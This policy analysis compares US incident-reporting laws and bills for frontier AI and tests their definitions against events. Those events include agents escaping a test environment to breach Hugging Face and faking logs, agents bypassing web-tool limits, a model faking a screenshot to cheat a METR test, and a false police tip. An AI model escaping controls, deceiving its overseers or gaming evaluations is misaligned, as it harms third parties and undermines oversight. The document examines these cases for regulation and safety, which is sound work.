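In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. An omission was enough to make the report false, which is close to how the SEC treats half-truths. The penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

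California had that power because Cruise needed its permission to operate. None of the three state AI laws requires a license to release a model, so officials in those states could not respond to an evasive report in the same way.

### Narratives that companies keep confidential

NHTSA publishes most of what it collects. It has decided that only three fields could contain trade secrets: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. To keep part of a narrative secret, a company must bracket the specific words and send the agency a letter and a certificate justifying the claim. Readers then see a notice in place of those words.

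In practice a company can mark nearly everything as confidential. Through 2025 Tesla claimed confidentiality for the narratives of its robotaxi crashes, while Waymo let NHTSA publish its own. A reader could learn the month, city and severity of a Tesla crash but not what the car had done. Cruise's omission was also in the narrative. If Cruise had filed a full account and marked the dragging as confidential, NHTSA would have known about it, and the public would have seen a redaction next to a serious injury. That would have been much better than an unmarked gap, but it would not have helped other cities decide whether to allow Cruise cars.

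Fixed fields matter most when a report has no narrative, but companies sometimes fill these in incorrectly too. According to NHTSA's public crash data page, some classified a driver-assistance system as an automated driving system, or the other way round. The agency is working with them on corrections and uses the latest version of each report in its charts. It could notice the errors because the answers came in categories it could compare.

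### Why regulators could prove these cases

Fixed fields alone would not have exposed Cruise. The vehicle's movement before the crash is among the movements that trigger an update, but the dragging came after the crash. The fields were useful because they tied the report to one car at one time and place, so officials could compare the narrative with a video of the same event. An SB 53 report can omit the names of the model and the victim, which makes that comparison much harder.

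The SEC compared what companies told investors with what their own staff had already found. It knew which companies to ask because the hack of SolarWinds was public. Cruise's regulators had a video, a victim and the police officers who came to the scene. Regulators in both industries could also demand the records. Outside a formal investigation, New York, Illinois and California have no express power to make an AI developer hand over its logs after an incident report.

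The most plausible excuse for a vague report is that the company didn't understand the event on the first day. Cruise had a duty to correct its reports, so it lost that excuse with its second report and its failure to update the first as soon as it could. Developers in California can still use that excuse, because SB 53 makes amending a report optional.

A car crash is a physical impact, which a company can hardly deny, and NHTSA counts it even if someone merely alleges damage. A developer's loss of control over a model has no such plain sign. An agent that gets around a limit on its web tools may be disobeying, misreading its instructions or doing what a careless engineer told it to do, and people with the full logs can disagree about which. Asking whether the automation was on doesn't help either, because the model is always on when an agent does something wrong.

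AI incidents also have fewer outside witnesses than car crashes do. The pedestrian in San Francisco was certain to notice the crash, but neither of the first two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed its models' intrusions. If a victim keeps records, as Hugging Face and the German wiki did, an official can compare them with the developer's account. Otherwise the only record belongs to the company writing the report. NHTSA's approach would still help in those cases if companies that must report incidents also had to keep their logs, because a former employee or an auditor could then show that a company knew more than it reported.

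## Alternative incident definitions tested on the same events

An AI incident has no sign as obvious as the impact in a car crash, so what companies must report depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. Since 2024, legislators, OpenAI and two legal researchers have proposed at least seven alternatives to the definition that California, New York and Illinois now share. Some would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, and one would require companies to file a report whenever a model misleads its testers.

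### The rival wordings

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. The bill tied that term to "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

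The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept SB 1047's four kinds of incident almost unchanged but reworded the condition attached to them. It set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 originally defined incidents more broadly than it does now. The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2025 would have required developers to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control that damaged property.

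Two bills in Congress define incidents more broadly than the state laws. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, lists six kinds of reportable activity. The July text of Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) copies the state definition but drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control.

OpenAI asked California on August 21 to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for serious incidents, and proposed a definition of the term, in a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The quoted passage does not ask California to require developers to report these incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on August 3 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California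 to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Arnold and Llerena propose the principle that companies should report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, and they leave the drafting to legislators.

| Version | What has to happen | Condition on harm or risk | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws today | Access to weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, or deception of the developer | Actual harm, or for deception "materially increased catastrophic risk" | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
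| SB 1047 (2024) | Autonomous behavior no user requested, theft or escape of weights, critical failure of controls, or unauthorized use causing critical harm | "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | The same, but any unauthorized use | "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", or the harm itself | 72 hours |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | The same four categories as today | None for weights or deception; for loss of control, injury or "damage to rights in money or property" | 15 days |
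| AI Incident Reporting Act | Evading oversight, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, or a near miss | Varies by category; none for evading oversight | 7 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same four categories as the state laws | None for weights or loss of control | 72 hours |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Conduct by a model in training or testing | "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise the third party's confidential information" | None in the quoted text |
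| Arnold and Llerena | Anything "unexpected", any sign of advanced ability in a high-risk field, or a safety or security failure | None | Depends on urgency |

### Five events

The events are the Hugging Face breach, Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police, a theft of model weights that injures nobody, a crime that a user commits with a model's help, and cheating confined to a test.

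The example of the user's crime is a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Claude Code to break into other organizations. The example of cheating is a case METR reported a few months before the breach, in which a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. The table assumes that each law covers the model involved, which is doubtful for Haiku 4.5.

| Version | Hugging Face breach | False police tip | Stolen weights, no injury | User's cyberattacks | Cheating in a test |
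|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws today | Arguable: depends on the deception category | No: the developer wasn't the one deceived | No: nobody was hurt | No: no harm on a catastrophic scale | No: no catastrophic risk |
| SB 1047 | Probably: unrequested behavior and failed controls | No: no added risk of mass harm | Probably: a thief could run the model without safeguards | Only if a critical failure of controls let it happen | No: no added risk of mass harm |
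| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Yes, on a fair reading: it was evidence of greater risk | No: no such evidence | Probably, for the same reason as SB 1047 | Probably: unauthorized use that showed greater risk | No: no such evidence |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Probably: cleanup costs and faked logs | No: no damage | Yes | No: users kept control of the model | No: it got past no controls |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes: it got into systems without authorization | Probably not: no instruction forbade submitting forms | Yes, and some attempts count | Yes, if the risk was serious | Yes: it deceived evaluators |
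| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if an escape is a loss of control | No: the model was doing its task | Yes | No: users kept control of the model | No: nothing escaped |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes | No: no security controls or secrets involved | No: the thief is a person | No: the product was already released | No: no third party |
| Arnold and Llerena | Yes, on all three grounds | Yes: unexpected, and unnoticed for 72 days | Yes: they name model theft | Yes: it showed advanced hacking ability | At first, but not once it is familiar |

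The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach a year later. The draft counted financial or property damage, and its deception category had no condition about catastrophic risk. Lawmakers later narrowed both provisions by limiting loss of control to cases of death or injury and adding the risk condition to deception.

Only Arnold and Llerena's principle clearly covers the police tip. Leaving the tip out of a state's emergency reports seems reasonable, since a spam filter had already caught it. The police needed a direct notice from Anthropic, which a wider incident definition would not have required.

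### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have applied, given the "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's list of incidents supports him, because the agents did things no user had requested and escaped through a failure of technical controls. The reporting duty had no exception for evaluations and did not depend on the model's release, so OpenAI could not have avoided it on the grounds that the test was internal.

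The weak point is the condition that introduces the list, which counted an incident only if it "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that its models were just as dangerous before the breach, which only revealed the risk. New York's 2025 wording avoids this argument because an incident only has to provide evidence of an increased risk.

There is a decent case that these events meet SB 1047's incident definition too. For several days, agents attacked a company's live systems with stolen passwords and no human directing them. Critical harm was still very unlikely, but more likely than if the agents had stayed in the test environment. SB 1047 did not require the increase in risk to be "material", whereas SB 53 does for deception.

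Wiener is therefore probably right, if the models were large enough. SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. If the models in the breach were below California's current threshold, as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has suggested, SB 1047 would not have covered them either.

A report under SB 1047 might not have added much. It would have been due by July 24 at the latest, three days after OpenAI's public statement, and the clause requiring it did not specify its contents. The bill's civil penalty applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, so a company that merely failed to file might have faced only a court order.

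Wiener's case is stronger for the months before the breach. OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, and if that activity met the definition, the attorney general would have heard about it long before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits from January 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that those audits and other duties could have helped prevent such incidents.

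Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren told the same site that they did not regret urging Governor Newsom to veto the bill. Khanna blames reinforcement learning for the breach and wants the federal government to regulate it.

### Waiting for harm

An advantage of requiring disclosure only after harm is that outsiders can often tell when a company has failed to report. An injured worker can complain to the state, but nobody outside the company may know about a near miss. However, Arnold and Llerena point out that a law limited to deaths and massive damage gives officials little information they would not get anyway.

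*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) uses a broader concept of an incident, which includes events that "did or could have caused harm". A law that used this wording as a trigger would need to limit "could have", because nearly any software fault could cause harm in some circumstances.

The AI Incident Reporting Act's definition includes near misses in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as luck or a third party's actions, prevented it. The Hugging Face breach fits well because the victim detected and stopped the attack. If OpenAI's own monitoring had caught the agents at the edge of the test environment, the near-miss clause would not have applied. This exclusion gives companies a reason to build safeguards that work, but also a reason to credit those safeguards when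 luck prevented the harm.

Moran's bill goes further and makes some capabilities reportable even if nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI would probably have had to report its Critical cyberattack rating for GPT-6 Astra within seven days. Officials would benefit from knowing the rating, but it is a finding about a model and fits better in a transparency report. Including such findings in an incident system makes incidents harder to count.

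### One word in OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's definition covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls "and" compromise its confidential information. It would not cover an agent that breaks into a hospital's network and deletes the appointment schedule but can't read any patient's file, because nothing confidential is compromised. Changing "and" to "or" would bring this case under the definition.

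OpenAI's definition might not cover the German wiki case, one of the company's own best-known incidents. If the site let anyone edit its pages, the agents that made thousands of edits there bypassed no security controls and saw nothing confidential. In its favor, the definition uses the word "could", so an attack doesn't have to succeed to count, and Calvin welcomed the company's acknowledgment that a model can be dangerous before its release.

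SB 53's deception category has a worse version of the same problem because it requires several contestable conditions to be met together. The definitions in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act were easier to satisfy because they required only one of four kinds of event, plus a single condition about risk.

### Lists and general standards

Arnold and Llerena's principle covers more of the five events than any other version, but it would also be the hardest to enforce. To avoid reporting, a company could say it had expected its model to misbehave, and an official would have to prove otherwise. A judge might also find "unexpected" too vague to support a penalty, although a list of examples would help.

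A list has the opposite weakness. Companies can tell what is on it, but it covers only the incidents its drafters thought of, and one purpose of incident reporting is to reveal unexpected ones. Moran's bill is meant to combine clarity with flexibility by letting the Secretary of Commerce add kinds of incident by rule.

Even a list of reportable incidents can be vague if its terms are vague. The FRONTIER Act requires a report of any "loss of control" but does not define the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, interprets this to mean that any model's escape from its test environment must be reported to the federal government within 72 hours. But under the criteria that OpenAI's John Lindsay gave California legislators, the agents that went looking for test answers may never have been out of control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a framework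 for governing frontier AI, noted that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control.

Lawmakers could avoid the phrase by describing something that logs can show. A developer might have to report when it reasonably believes that:

- someone has obtained or altered a frontier model's weights without permission, or
- a model has entered, changed or disrupted an outside computer system without authorization, when no user asked it to, or
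- a model has deceived its developer to get past controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior.

This draft would cover the Hugging Face breach and the stolen weights without anyone having to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. It would leave out the cheating in METR's test. It would probably also leave out the police tip, since the website invited the public to submit tips. The Chinese group's attacks would not count either, because users directed them. A periodic report on misuse would be a better way to fill that gap, since companies with millions of users catch criminals regularly.

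### When the deadline starts

SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned of it or learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that it had occurred. The deadline in New York's final law still starts at one of two similar points. Moran's bill gives developers seven days from when they know, or reasonably believe, that something reportable has happened.

If OpenAI first learned that its models were responsible on July 21, the day it said so, a report would have been due on July 24 under SB 1047, July 28 under Moran's bill and August 5 under SB 53. The deadlines would be earlier if it had reason to believe so sooner. Moran's bill is also unusual in requiring the report to give the date or approximate period when the developer discovered the relevant information, which an official could use to check whether the report was late.

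Some reports based on a reasonable belief will turn out to be wrong, so companies should be allowed to correct them. Moran's bill goes further than the state laws by requiring supplemental reports as important new information becomes available.

Newsom's panel of experts wants reports within 48 hours, whereas Arnold and Llerena think a company in OpenAI's position could contain the problem first. Both are partly right about the Hugging Face breach. A full explanation could have waited for weeks, but the agents had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software that other organizations might have been using. Those organizations needed a warning, and a two-line notice naming the software would have been enough.

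### Wording in the statute or in regulations

ARI criticizes SB 53 for lacking "updateability" because a state agency can recommend better definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The speed at which AI changes is a good argument for letting an agency do more. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which proposes compulsory reporting of such threats, notes that OpenAI's newest system had reached "medium" risk in two categories only seven months after an earlier assessment.

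Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to be able to remove events from the list once people understand them. An agency could have required reports of cheating in tests when the behavior was new, then dropped the requirement.

Leaving the definition to regulators can delay a law for years. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, and according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later. Moran's bill runs this risk because it covers no models until the Commerce Department designates them. The department would have 180 days, but if it missed the deadline, the duty would apply to no one.

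SB 1047 had a sensible safeguard for its definition of a covered model. A state agency was to write a new definition by 2027, and if it failed, the one in the statute would stay in force. Lawmakers could define incidents the same way, with a list that applies from the first day and an office that can revise it.

The FRONTIER Act gives regulators less discretion than it seems to. They could require more information in each report, but the act fixes the definition of an incident and lets them only raise the computing threshold. Ruling out a lower threshold is strange now that companies can train leading models with less computing power than before.

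A state that revises its incident definition alone also complicates reporting. California, New York and Illinois, whose laws AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines together, now use the same definition, so a developer has to classify each event only once. OpenAI favors what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become a national standard. If California widened its definition first, developers could apply the wider one everywhere, but they would report more than the other states require.

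### Would wider definitions produce too many reports?

METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Under Moran's bill, each attempt to deceive evaluators could require a detailed report within a week, unless the test was designed to provoke the deception. A company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, so its lawyers would tell it to report everything. Officials would then have to search through thousands of reports of fake screenshots to find another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

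The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the industry's safety body, stresses getting actionable information to the right people in time. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise say California must decide early how to sort incident information. But they expect serious incidents to become more frequent, and they also want the government to hear enough about them.

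Based on the available numbers, a rule about outside systems seems unlikely to produce too many reports to handle. By September, Anthropic had searched 481 million transcripts and found only four cases of models breaking into other organizations, and most of the further cases it described in October were minor. Companies could report minor events as monthly totals, much as carmakers report less serious robotaxi crashes once a month.

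So far, companies seem more likely to report too little than too much. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two examples from 2026, an incident in May involving RubyGems and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian one. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the EU's definition may be part of the reason.

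According to Quiver Quantitative's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, another bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would have federal agencies collect voluntary reports of AI "flaws". The term includes vulnerabilities, accidents, misuse and other undesirable behavior, with or without bad intent. A definition that broad would be unworkable if failing to report carried penalties, but voluntary reporting could supplement a shorter list of incidents that must be reported.

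#### Companies that stop looking

A company that must report what its tests reveal has a reason to test less. Moran's bill reduces that incentive by barring anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. Governments also could not use the report to regulate or penalize the developer, except for breaking the reporting law itself. The developer would remain liable for anything that investigators proved from other sources. This protection has a serious drawback, because a state attorney general who learned of a break-in only from a report would have to find separate evidence before suing.

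OpenAI's proposal deals with the problem more directly because it would require companies to monitor their models, so they could not avoid finding incidents by choosing not to look. Requiring both monitoring and reporting would do more than requiring either alone.

Monitoring is expensive, however. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, warning that such rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller ones. Kimura still accepts that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI itself argued a year earlier that small companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. California could limit the monitoring duty to large frontier developers, which already have more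 than $500 million in revenue.

#### Reports that help attackers

A good incident report may describe an unrepaired flaw, and each office that holds a copy could leak it. The FRONTIER Act would let every state attorney general sign up to receive reports. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Both bills restrict access or require protective procedures, but having so many recipients makes leaks harder to prevent.

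Secrecy also has drawbacks. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, with publicly asking many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach. Most of the danger in disclosure comes from the technical instructions for exploiting a flaw, which officials rarely need on the first day. A first notice could name the affected software and leave out those instructions until the software's maker has fixed the flaw.
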